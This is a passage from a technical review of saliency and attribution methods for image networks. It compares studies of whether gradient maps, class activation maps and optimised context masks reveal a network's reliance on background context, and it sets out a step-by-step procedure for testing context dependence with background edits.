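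They adapted SmoothGrad to explain one lesion at a time. Like Hoyer and colleagues, they had to combine the derivatives of many outputs, one for each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) in the lesion. Averaging them makes the maps of large lesions fainter. If a voxel of surrounding tissue affects only the ten nearest output voxels, with a derivative of 0.5 for each, the average is 0.25 for a lesion of 20 voxels and 0.01 for one of 500. Hoyer and colleagues' context maps also become fainter when a piece of context influences only the nearby part of a large object.

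Spagnolo and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest derivative, with its sign:

M(v) = (1/N) Σₙ Dₙ(v, u*), where Dₙ(v, u) = ∂y(xₙ)[u] / ∂xₙ[v].

Here xₙ is the n-th of N = 50 noisy copies of the scan, y[u] is the raw output at voxel u, and u* is the lesion voxel u at which |Dₙ(v, u)| is largest. In the example, both lesions now get 0.5, but the calculation takes more computing time. A lesion of 100 mm³ contains 100 voxels at the scans' resolution of 1 mm, so ordinary backpropagation needs 100 backward passes for each noisy copy, or 5,000 in total.

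In FLAIR, the gradients were positive inside a lesion and negative around it, so a slightly brighter lesion or slightly darker surroundings would raise the lesion's score. In MPRAGE, the signs were reversed. The network thus responds to the contrast between a lesion and the tissue around it. A context map of absolute values would not show these signs.

#### Restoring the tissue step by step

Spagnolo and colleagues also tested directly how much the network depends on a lesion's surroundings. For 178 lesions of 90 to 120 mm³, they set everything outside the lesion to zero, then restored the surrounding tissue in 25 steps, up to a distance of 25 mm. They counted a lesion as found if the network gave at least one of its voxels a probability above 0.3.

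The network did not detect the isolated lesions. It found all 178 once 7 mm of tissue surrounded them, and its scores stopped rising at 12 to 15 mm. The network may have failed partly because isolated lesions look unlike anything in the training data. But a smaller experiment with ten patients also suggests that the surroundings matter. The network detected a lesion that the researchers had copied into healthy white matter, but missed the same lesion in the black area outside the skull, even when they copied 3 mm of its original surroundings with it.

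Completely black surroundings made the lesions disappear from the output. Yet the FLAIR gradients indicate that darker surroundings raise a lesion's score, so a user who extrapolated from them would have expected an isolated lesion to be especially easy to detect. Both results can be true because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Blacking out the tissue in MPRAGE, where the gradients around a lesion have the opposite sign, may also have lowered the scores.

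In one example, the gradients also extended about three times as far from the lesion as the farthest tissue that improved the scores, reaching zero at about 44 mm. Weak saliency far from the lesion is therefore poor evidence that the tissue there matters.

The lesion study shows context dependence but does not test for context bias. Lesions normally have brain tissue around them, so it is reasonable for a network to use that tissue. The study did not plant a bias, so it did not test whether the maps can reveal a misleading association. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer network.

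### Class activation maps in segmentation

Much recent work on segmentation uses class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known. These maps use gradients at an inner layer, where each value summarises an area of the image, so a bright spot does not show which pixels in that area mattered. Results for these maps therefore cannot be assumed to apply to vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

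#### Crack tips

*Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2026) compares seven class activation methods on one network, which finds the tips of fatigue cracks in metal from measurements of how the surface has shifted. The researchers removed or inserted the areas each method ranked highly and observed how the prediction changed. The four methods that use gradients did better on these tests than the three that do not. Talies and colleagues caution that such results depend on the architecture, the task and the data, so each new case needs its own evaluation.

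Their second experiment is more relevant to context. During training, they added a term that rewards the network when its map resembles a chosen target:

L = L_prediction + λ L_explanation.

L_explanation falls as the map and the target become more alike, and λ sets the strength of the reward for this similarity. Two targets marked the area of high mechanical stress around the crack tip, and the other two deliberately marked corners of the image. The researchers trained ten networks with each target and ten without any.

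| Target of the map | Segmentation loss | Deletion score before steering | Deletion score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, two levels | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lower numbers are better in every column. The deletion score measures how quickly the prediction deteriorates when the highest-ranked areas are removed first. Networks with maps steered to the corners segmented crack tips about as well as the unsteered ones. If they had come to rely on the corners, removing the highlighted areas should have made the prediction deteriorate at least as quickly as in the unsteered networks. It deteriorated more slowly when the maps were steered to a single corner. The change for two corners is too small to distinguish from the variation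 between training runs.

The map can therefore change more than the network's reliance on context does. If someone trains a network to keep its Grad-CAM maps off the background, maps that avoid the background afterwards are not enough to show that the network has stopped using it.

#### Leakage outside the target

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) graded segmentation maps partly by "off-target leakage". They tested three pretrained networks on two collections of everyday photographs, neither of which had a planted bias. Both of their gradient-based methods are class activation maps.

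To measure leakage, they take the 20% of pixels outside the object that a map ranks highest, replace them with an average value, and compute

ODD = (s(x) − s(x′)) / s(x).

Here x′ is the altered image, and s is the average probability of the object's class inside the object's region. The benchmark treats a large absolute value as a fault in the map. It also divides this value by the corresponding drop for pixels inside the object.

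In this test the context changes and the object does not, so the absolute value of ODD measures context dependence. Suppose the network recognises a cyclist by the bicycle, and one map marks the bicycle as the most important context while another marks an irrelevant patch of sky. Covering the bicycle changes the prediction, so the first map gets a poor leakage score. The second gets a good score because covering the sky has little effect. The first map is more accurate about context, so the ranking should be reversed when judging context maps.

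The results also show how a measure can create an apparent difference between architectures. For one of the class activation methods on the Pascal VOC photographs, the measure's average absolute value was about 2.57 with DeepLabV3, 0.27 with FCN and 0.12 with LRASPP. Sakib and colleagues attribute the DeepLabV3 outlier to an effect specific to its backbone. But a probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so a value above 1 means that covering the context *raised* the object's probability in at least some images. An object whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.30 contributes a value of 29. A few objects to which DeepLabV3 initially gave very low probabilities could therefore produce the outlier.

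The method that performs best on leakage and on deletion inside the object works by covering parts of the image and recording the drop in s. The benchmark evaluates maps with nearly the same operation, which gives this method an advantage over gradient-based methods.

### Vision transformers

Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only derivatives, so they also work on transformers, but good results on convolutional networks may not carry over. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods, including these three, to eight networks under fixed conditions. They concluded that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. They count seven of the eight networks as transformer variants, so the comparison relies on a single convolutional network.

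Gradient methods have a weakness on Swin, a transformer that computes self-attention within small windows of the image. Information passes less directly between windows than within them, so the gradients can form patterns that follow the windows' borders. In a context map, such a border could look like the edge of an important background region.

Their localisation measures, like many earlier tests, give higher scores to saliency inside an object's box or outline, so they are unsuitable for grading context maps. *DAVE* (2026) has the same problem. It introduces a gradient-based method for transformers, compares it with SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and presents weaker background responses as an improvement.

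A saliency method can do poorly on a transformer for reasons other than the architecture. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion score, where lower is better, of 0.492 for Grad-CAM on a small vision transformer, no better than the 0.480 for a random ranking. Attention rollout, which traces information through the transformer's attention values, scored 0.221 on the same network. But Grad-CAM also did badly on convolutional networks, scoring between 0.495 and 0.525, so these results don't show that the transformer caused its poor score. The Grad-CAM results concern class activation maps and provide little evidence about pixel gradients.

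In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with four other methods on ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, an older and a newer convolutional network. Integrated gradients came last on both networks by each of four new measures, which test whether a map distinguishes a class from its rivals or explains a group of related classes. By four older measures, it beat SHAP, one of the other four methods, on both networks. The order of these two methods therefore changed with the set of measures but not between the two networks. Elisha and colleagues did not run integrated gradients on their two vision transformers.

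None of these comparisons evaluates saliency maps against a planted context bias, so it is unknown whether integrated gradients would detect the digit's texture in a transformer, as they did with three convolutional backbones.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the saliency method, and it often produces clearer gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces the effect to a hidden penalty on the gradient. In this kind of training, an adversary may change every pixel by up to ε to increase the loss L. For a small ε, the worst change raises each pixel with a positive derivative by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative one by ε. The loss then becomes approximately

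L(x) + ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

Minimising this expression also reduces the sum of absolute gradients. Penalties of this form are known to push many small values to zero, which leaves a map with a few strong pixels.

A sparse map can highlight the context instead of the object. Suppose a network can recognise a horse by either the animal or the road. If the animal is the more reliable clue, the network can lower the penalty by ignoring the road, with little loss of accuracy. If nearly all horses in the training data stand on roads and many are hard to see, the network may do better to ignore the animal. Its map could still be clean, but it would depend heavily on context.

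A clean map of a robust network also does not explain the ordinary network it replaces. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, so the two networks may use different features. The closest experiment to a test with a planted bias is from 2021, when Shah and colleagues found less feature leakage after adversarial training. It involved no context bias, so it does not show that robust networks' maps would reveal one.

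### Agreement with radiologists

Radiologists can outline a disease on a chest X-ray independently of the network, and researchers can measure how well a saliency map matches the outline. A poor match doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong, because the network may use something other than the disease, such as the small cross that accompanied every tumour in the imagined X-rays.

A saliency map can match a radiologist's marking and still hide a shortcut. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a map that marks the collapsed part of the lung matches the radiologist's marking but misrepresents what the network used. The level of agreement therefore cannot show whether a map is faithful unless another test has established what the network relies on.

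Using several architectures does not solve this problem. If one network's maps match the outlines better than another's, that network may use the disease more, or the saliency method may work better on that network.

### Where the disagreements come from

The main studies differ in so many ways that their results rarely contradict each other directly. In the table, "pixel gradients" covers vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

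| Study | Task and architecture | Form of the maps | Bias | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer and colleagues, main test | Digit segmentation; U-Net with VGG16 | Pixel gradients, absolute values; integrated gradients without the difference factor | Planted texture, strong and weak | Average context saliency; share in the correct half | Only integrated gradients detected the bias; all three located it near chance |
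| Hoyer and colleagues, backbones | Same task; VGG16, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | Same | Planted texture, weak | Same | Same pattern of detection; level of context saliency varied with backbone |
| Yang and Kim | Object and scene classification; ResNet-50 | Pixel gradients, positive values; Grad-CAM | Pasted objects, mostly uninformative | Saliency on the object across networks and images | Vanilla gradients gave few false positives but little contrast between networks |
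| Adhikari and colleagues | Photograph classification; convolutional networks and transformers | Mostly class activation maps | None planted; altered backgrounds | Context's share of saliency | Over 30% on a context of black pixels |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | X-ray and dog classification; small convolutional network and ResNet-50 | Pixel gradients | Planted tag, stripes or blur | Similarity to the correct map | Tag visible, also in normal networks; blur missed |
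| Spagnolo and colleagues | Lesion segmentation; 3D U-Net | SmoothGrad with signs, strongest derivative | None planted | Sign and size of gradients; separate masking test | Opposite signs inside and around lesions; 7 mm of tissue needed to find all |
| Talies and colleagues | Crack-tip segmentation; U-Net | Class activation maps | None planted; maps steered in training | Deletion score; segmentation loss | Maps steered to corners without loss of performance |
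| Sakib and colleagues | Photograph segmentation; three networks | Class activation maps; covering regions | None planted | Effect of covering pixels inside and outside the object | Covering regions gave the least leakage |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Image classification; eight networks, mostly transformers | 13 methods, including pixel gradients | None planted | Five measures, including localisation and faithfulness | Rankings did not reliably transfer |
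| Elisha and colleagues | Photograph classification; ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt | Original integrated gradients and four others | None planted | Effect of covering salient pixels on classes and groups | Integrated gradients last on the new measures, ahead of SHAP on the older ones |

Some of the results disagree because the tests measure different things. In the same networks, integrated gradients succeeded at detecting the texture but failed at locating it. Saliency on a bicycle beside a rider would count in favour of a map in a test of context detection, but against it in a test of leakage or overlap with the object. Combining both kinds of result into one ranking of methods would therefore be meaningless.

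The visibility of the signal explains other differences in the results. Adebayo and colleagues' maps of biased networks matched the correct map much better for the hospital tag than for the blurred background, although part of the gap may arise because the correct map for blur is debatable. The digit textures give cleaner evidence because the expected area was always half of the background, and the scores for vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad still varied widely between textures.

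The best evidence that architecture matters is the shift in context saliency between the three U-Net backbones, because the images, saliency methods and measure were the same. Nishankar and colleagues also kept these constant, so their changes in ranking probably reflect differences between the networks, although they did not test for context bias. The crack-tip research provides weaker evidence. Talies and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for two networks with similar predictions, and the maps highlight the crack's path for one network and the area ahead of its tip for the other. The networks may rely on different parts of the image, or Grad-CAM may represent the same reliance differently, and the maps alone are not enough to tell which.

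## How to check a network for context dependence

When a saliency map highlights the background, changing the background can show whether it affected the prediction. A sound check therefore starts with edited images, uses gradient maps to suggest further edits, and then tests those edits.

### The procedure

1. Write down the suspected feature, the class it may affect, and the change in output that would confirm the suspicion. "The network uses the background" is too vague to test. "The network recognises fewer horses when a meadow replaces the road" is specific enough. Without such a statement, it is easy to browse through maps until one of them seems to support a story.

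2. Change or remove the feature, leave the object's pixels alone, and run the network again. This measures context dependence directly, so it comes before any map. Ordinary test accuracy is no substitute, because test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images. Make a control edit as well, such as replacing the road with a different road, so that damage from cutting and pasting affects both versions. Record the raw class scores along with the labels, because a score can fall a long way before the label changes.

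3. Compute gradient maps for the predicted class and its closest rival, and list the context regions they highlight. These regions are leads for further edits. Include images that the network gets wrong and images that contain the suspected feature. An empty list does not clear the network, since a blurred background may leave no visible mark in a map.

4. Compare each lead with maps from a reference model, maps of classes that are not under suspicion, and maps for several versions of the feature, such as asphalt, gravel and cobbles. A reference model exposes false alarms like the hospital tags that normal networks' maps also highlighted. The other classes show how much context saliency the architecture produces for any object. Several textures are necessary because vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad can give the same kind of bias a high score with one texture and a low score with another.

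5. Set the threshold on planted cases. Train some copies of the network with a planted bias that resembles the suspected one and others without it. Confirm with edited images that only the first group relies on the feature, then choose the context score that best separates the groups. A threshold for a crisp watermark may not work for a blurred background. The number of networks matters too. If none of 20 normal networks exceeds the threshold, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

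6. Confirm each remaining lead with a new edit, on images that played no part in finding it. Remove the feature where it is present and add it where it is absent. If either a road or a fence might be enough for the label "horse", remove both at once, because removing only one may change nothing.

A network counts as dependent on a highlighted context region if editing that region changes the output more than the control edit does. To call this context bias, the user also needs to show that the effect is larger than in a reference model whose training data lacked the correlation. A user who cannot train networks has to skip the planted cases, and should then treat every highlighted region as an untested lead.

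### When the map and the background swap disagree

Suppose a user suspects that a network recognises horses partly by roads. The numbers in this example are invented. The user collects 200 photographs of horses on roads beside a fence, all of which the suspect network and a reference model label correctly. The user then edits only the surroundings and counts how many photographs keep the label "horse".

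| Edit | Suspect network | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Different road | 190 | 192 |
| Meadow instead of road | 120 | 186 |
| Different fence | 191 | 193 |
| No fence | 188 | 191 |

The user also computes vanilla gradient maps of the original photographs and divides each region's average saliency by that of the whole image. The ratio for the road is 0.4 in both networks. The ratio for the fence is 3.1 in the suspect network and 2.9 in the reference model.

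The edits show that the suspect network depends far more on the road than on the fence, whereas the maps would lead the user to investigate the fence and ignore the road. Replacing the road with a meadow instead of a different road reduces the suspect network's correct labels by 70, or 35 percentage points, and the reference model's by only 6, or 3 points. Removing the fence reduces them by 3 and 2, respectively. The edits settle whether the network depends on context because they measure the change in output that defines context dependence.

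The gradients could still be correct. Edge filters in almost any network respond to the fine stripes of a fence, while asphalt is smooth. If the suspect network is also very confident about horses on roads, the gradients of its probabilities will be small everywhere. Comparing the two networks would have warned the user about the fence, but these maps would not have revealed that the network depends on the road.

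The meadow result may have occurred because the road supported "horse" or because the meadow supported "cow". Placing the horses on a third background, such as a beach, can separate these explanations. If about 120 horses keep their label on the beach, the main cause is the loss of the road, but if about 190 keep it, the main cause is the meadow.

A saliency map can also differ strongly from the reference model's map even when the edit changes few labels. The user should then check whether the edit lowered the raw score without changing the label, and whether the network relied on another feature once the first was removed. If neither happened, the edits don't support the dependence suggested by the map, though a different replacement might still have an effect.

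### The optimised context mask

Each edit tests one suspected context dependence. Optimising a context mask is a way to search for the relevant context instead, by finding the least context that restores a prediction. In the textured-digit experiment, this method found the correct half of the background far more reliably than the gradient methods did.

Hoyer and colleagues start with the object alone. They keep the photograph x inside the request region R and fill everything else with a constant colour, which gives the image p(x, R). The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for each block of the image, and the network receives the mixture

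x_M = M ∘ x + (1 − M) ∘ p(x, R).

The surroundings stay plain where the mask M is 0 and show the original context where M is 1. The mask has no effect inside the object, because the two images are identical there.

The method then looks for the mask that minimises

λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f_c(x) − f_c(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁.

The first term penalizes the size of the mask. The second, the preservation loss, is the average amount by which the probability of class c inside the object falls below its value in the full photograph. Because of the maximum with 0, a probability above the original value contributes zero to this loss. The weight λ sets how heavily context is penalized relative to lost probability.

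The search uses gradients only to determine how to adjust the mask at each step. It minimises a quantity that compares the network's output on the photograph with its output on a heavily edited version, so that quantity reflects large changes to the context.

In this invented example of how λ works, a network gives a rider a probability of 0.90 in the full photograph and 0.30 on a plain background. The table's second column gives the probability, and the next four give the total cost, with mask size counted in blocks.

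| Context restored | Probability of "rider" | Cost, λ = 0.01 | Cost, λ = 0.05 | Cost, λ = 0.1 | Cost, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| One wheel | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.15 | **0.20** | 0.80 |
| Both wheels | 0.88 | 0.04 | **0.12** | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| Both wheels and a block of road | 0.90 | **0.03** | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. For the same network and photograph, the mask can have three, two, one or no blocks, depending on λ.

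For the digits, Hoyer and colleagues used a 4 × 4 mask, λ = 0.05, and 100 steps of gradient descent, starting from a mask filled with 0.5. For Cityscapes, they used a finer mask of 16 × 32 blocks, λ = 0.01, and 80 steps. Each image therefore takes about 100 backward passes for the digits and about 80 for Cityscapes, compared with one for a vanilla gradient.

#### Empty masks

If the network gives the object its original probability when it sees the object alone, the best mask is empty. This typically happened for large, clearly recognisable cars and pedestrians in the street scenes. Hoyer and colleagues regard an empty mask as a valid result, showing that the network does not need context to segment the object.

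However, a mask can also be empty because the penalty for including context outweighs the probability it restores. Suppose 15 blocks of background each add 0.04 to the rider's probability, raising it from 0.30 to 0.90. At λ = 0.05, each block adds 0.05 to the penalty but restores only 0.04. The empty mask scores 0.60 in lost probability and the full one 0.75 in penalties, so the method returns the empty mask, which has the lower score, although the prediction depends heavily on context. The method could miss diffuse features, such as the colour of the light in a scene, in this way. Reporting the probability for the object alone beside each mask would expose the problem, since 0.30 is far from 0.90.

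#### Riders and bicycles

Hoyer and colleagues added up the mask values for each class of pixel under the mask in the Cityscapes street scenes. They did this separately for riders the network labelled correctly and riders it labelled "person".

| Share of context saliency on | Labelled "rider" | Labelled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 22% | 10% |
| Motorcycles | 3% | 1% |
| Road | 17% | 13% |
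| Buildings | 11% | 24% |

One would expect this difference if the network used bicycles to recognise riders. For large objects, the study also compared the masks with a band of pixels around each object. The masks put more weight on bicycles than the band did, so closeness to riders alone does not explain the bicycles' share.

The comparison between correct and incorrect labels is less controlled. It uses 160 images with correctly labelled riders and 67 with mislabelled ones, and the request region in each covers only the pixels with the label in question. In one published example, the network labelled a rider's legs "rider" and the upper body "person". The upper body is farther from the bicycle, which may account for some of the difference. The percentages also exclude images with an empty mask or a preservation loss that stayed above 0.1. They measure how context saliency was distributed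 where the method found some, not how many riders the network recognised by their bicycles.

The mask shows that restoring the bicycle to an otherwise plain image can recover the label. The network might still keep the label if only the bicycle were removed from the street scene, because the other context might be enough. Testing this would require painting over the bicycle and leaving the rest of the street in place.

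### Limits of the mask

#### Unnatural images

A person in front of plain grey looks unlike a normal street photograph, and the network may be reacting to that difference. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied this effect, called missingness bias, a systematic distortion of predictions caused by blanking out parts of an input. Their vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. In general, the errors leaned towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches most likely to contain the tumour visible.

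Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after the blanking:

bias = Σ_c q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c)],

where p(c) is the share of original images that get label c and q(c) is the share of blanked images. Suppose that a network with two classes labels 50% of the scans "tumour" before the blanking and 20% after it. The bias is then 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. If the shares do not change, it is zero.

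Missingness bias can make the context mask show dependence that isn't there. If plain surroundings push the network towards "person" for any figure, the method will restore some context just to make the picture look normal, and the mask will include context that the network did not need in the original photograph. A user can check for this by computing the bias on object-only images. But a network that really recognises horses by roads will also predict "horse" less often when all roads are removed, so comparing several fills and a reference model is more informative than a single bias value.

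Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction. They leave the network unchanged and add a linear layer that turns its raw scores z into Wz + b, fitted so that predictions for blanked images match those for the originals. On brain scans, this improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, two methods that work by blanking inputs. They did not test it on context masks. A correction fitted to images without context will learn to raise the "horse" score whenever the road is missing, which would remove evidence of real context dependence together with the artefact.

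#### Resolution, penalty and opposing evidence

The mask's coarse blocks limit how precisely it can locate context. Cityscapes photographs measure 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, so each block in the 16 × 32 grid covers about 64 × 64 pixels. A block beside a distant rider can contain a wheel, some road and part of a parked car. For the comparison of correct and incorrect labels, the study accepted objects as small as 625 pixels, about 15% of one block. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that small objects add noise to the class percentages. Finer masks would be more precise, but they make it easier for the search to exploit tiny, meaningless patterns.

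The weight of the size penalty, λ, has no natural value. On the digits, a larger λ improved localisation but somewhat reduced detection. Hoyer and colleagues also found that the final mask usually contains more than the network needs and can often be shrunk without much harm to the prediction. A user should compute masks for several values of λ and trust mainly the regions that persist across them.

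The method misses context that lowers a class's probability, as with the digits that resembled the biased one. When a network labels the cow on the road "horse", a mask for "horse" can find the road, because restoring the road raises the horse probability. A mask for "cow" will be empty, because the cow probability is already higher without the road than in the photograph, and the maximum with 0 makes the loss zero in that case. A user who computes only the mask for the correct class would wrongly conclude that context played no part in the error.

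### Object detectors in new surroundings

Object detectors draw a box around each object and label it. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested how five detectors, including convolutional and transformer-based designs, respond when an object's surroundings change. The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

In the main test of natural backgrounds, they cut the object out of each of 1,079 single-object photographs and pasted it onto 30 scenes without detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN). These increases are relative, so a detector that misses 10 of 100 objects in the original photographs would miss 19 after a 90% increase and about 33 after a 227% increase.

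Pasting may account for some of the rise. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same overall pattern however they blended the objects into the scenes, but they do not report pasting each object back onto its own background as a control. Their comparison between different scenes is stronger evidence because all of those images contain pasted objects.

They ranked the scenes by how often an object occurs in them, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

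NPMI(o, s) = log [P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / (−log P(o, s)).

P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(s) is the share that show scene s, and P(o, s) is the share with both. NPMI is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Suppose 10% of all images contain pizza, 1% show a pizzeria, and half of the pizzeria images contain pizza. Then P(o, s) is 0.005, five times the chance level, and NPMI is 0.30.

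For each object, Zlotnikov and colleagues checked whether the detector produced any sufficiently overlapping box, even one with very low confidence. The share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5% in the least compatible fifth of the pairings, by 3.6% in the middle fifth and by 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. Pasting alone cannot explain the large gap between the least compatible and middle fifths, but differences in the scenes' brightness or clutter may contribute to it.

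Unaltered photographs showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Average precision, a summary of detection accuracy, was 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least compatible scenes than for those in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible scenes. Editing can't explain these drops, but objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could make them harder to detect.

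The drop in highly compatible scenes means that a background that suits the object is not necessarily a neutral control, so a check should use several replacement backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because detectors learn specific arrangements of light, scale and position, which a pasted object violates even in a typical scene.

The choice of plain fill affects the result. On average, missed objects rose by 13% with a solid colour, 20% with a smooth gradient and 32% with blurry noise. All three fills remove the same scenery, so the differences must come from the fills themselves. In classification, however, Bersch and colleagues found little difference between black, white and noise fills.

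Most of the lost detections had no usable box, while the boxes that remained kept nearly the same confidence. This limits what a saliency map can add, because a map has to be computed from an output. If an edit leaves an object without a box, the user has to compute the map on the original photograph.

### Classifying pieces of background

One can also show the network only the context. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, the study of agricultural images, cropped a 20 × 20 pixel patch from each corner and the centre of every test image and enlarged each patch to the network's input size. Four convolutional networks, trained only on full images, then classified the patches. The table shows averages over networks and patch positions.

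| Dataset | Full image | Patch | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| OpenSprayer | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| Cassava | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% |
| Sugarcane | 77.5% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| PlantVillage | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Oxford 102 | 86.2% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| PlantDoc | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Uneven class sizes can produce high patch accuracy without any information in the background. If half of all images belong to one class, a network that assigns every patch to that class scores 50%, whatever the number of classes. The study therefore repeated the test on the top four datasets with the same number of images from each class.

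The DeepWeeds result fell almost to chance. On WeedCrop, two of the four networks also fell to 50% and the other two stayed above it. Only OpenSprayer remained clearly above chance with every network. The comparison with chance in the first table would therefore have greatly overstated the DeepWeeds result, so anyone who repeats this test should balance the classes before drawing conclusions.

Even a balanced result is limited, because a centre patch may show the plant itself, and so may a corner patch if the plant fills the picture. The enlarged patches are also blurry and unlike the training images. Most importantly, the test shows only whether a piece of background is enough for a correct answer. A network that can use the soil alone may not use it when the plant is also visible, and only editing the full image can establish whether it does.

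### Pooling maps over many images

Single maps vary, so some methods combine maps from a whole test set. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare a Grad-CAM map with a mask of the object, or with the network's map for another attribute. They first divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1, and then compute

A(M₁, M₂) = Σᵢ M₁ᵢ M₂ᵢ / Σᵢ ((M₁ᵢ + M₂ᵢ)/2)².

The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. For example, in an image of four blocks with a bird in the first, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0). A map that splits its saliency between the first two blocks is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and its score is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

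Serianni and colleagues tested the measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird in the training images, from 50%, where the background carries no information about the type, to 100%. At each level they trained 20 ResNet-18 networks and averaged the results. As the share of matching images rose, the overlap between the maps and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-recognised combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%.

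The score and the networks' behaviour therefore moved together in this planted test, which is better support than most class activation maps have. Serianni and colleagues say the fall in the score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy. However, between the two extremes the score dropped by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, so the score can rank these networks but not measure the size of the effect.

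A user also cannot tell whether a score of 0.5 is low without knowing the size of the objects and the score of a reference model. The formula gives a completely even map a score of 4q/(1 + 3q) when the object fills a share q of the image. That is 0.57 for an object that fills a quarter of the image and 0.31 for one that fills a tenth.

Comparing the maps of two attributes can suggest a possible dependence that the labels alone do not. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the label "male", but the network's maps for blond hair resembled its maps for "male" more closely than its maps for wavy hair did. This difference needs further testing, because the network can use different colours or shapes in the same location for two attributes. The scores also come from Grad-CAM, so the Waterbirds result does not validate vanilla gradients,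 SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

### Labels, masks and extra models

The checks differ greatly in what a user has to supply.

| Check | Labels and masks | Extra models |
|---|---|---|
| Background swap | Object masks; replacement scenes, including controls | None for dependence; a reference model for bias |
| Gradient maps with a threshold | Object masks | A reference model and networks with planted biases |
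| Optimised context mask | A request region, which a segmentation network can supply | None |
| Zlotnikov and colleagues' scene test | Object outlines and boxes; scene labels | A separate detector to count which objects occur in which scenes |
| Background patches | Class labels | None |
| Attention IoU | Object masks, or labels for a second attribute | Less biased networks for comparison |

Using background patches is the easiest way to find out whether a dataset's backgrounds give away the class, so it is a reasonable first test before anyone draws object masks. A background swap needs masks, and their quality affects the result. A mask that is too loose leaves a rim of road around the horse, which may be enough to preserve a biased prediction. If the mask is too tight, it cuts off hooves and ears, and the network may fail because the animal is no longer recognisable. Zlotnikov and colleagues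 trimmed one pixel from the edge of each object and softened the new edge. Repeating a swap with slightly larger and smaller masks shows whether the conclusion depends on the outline.
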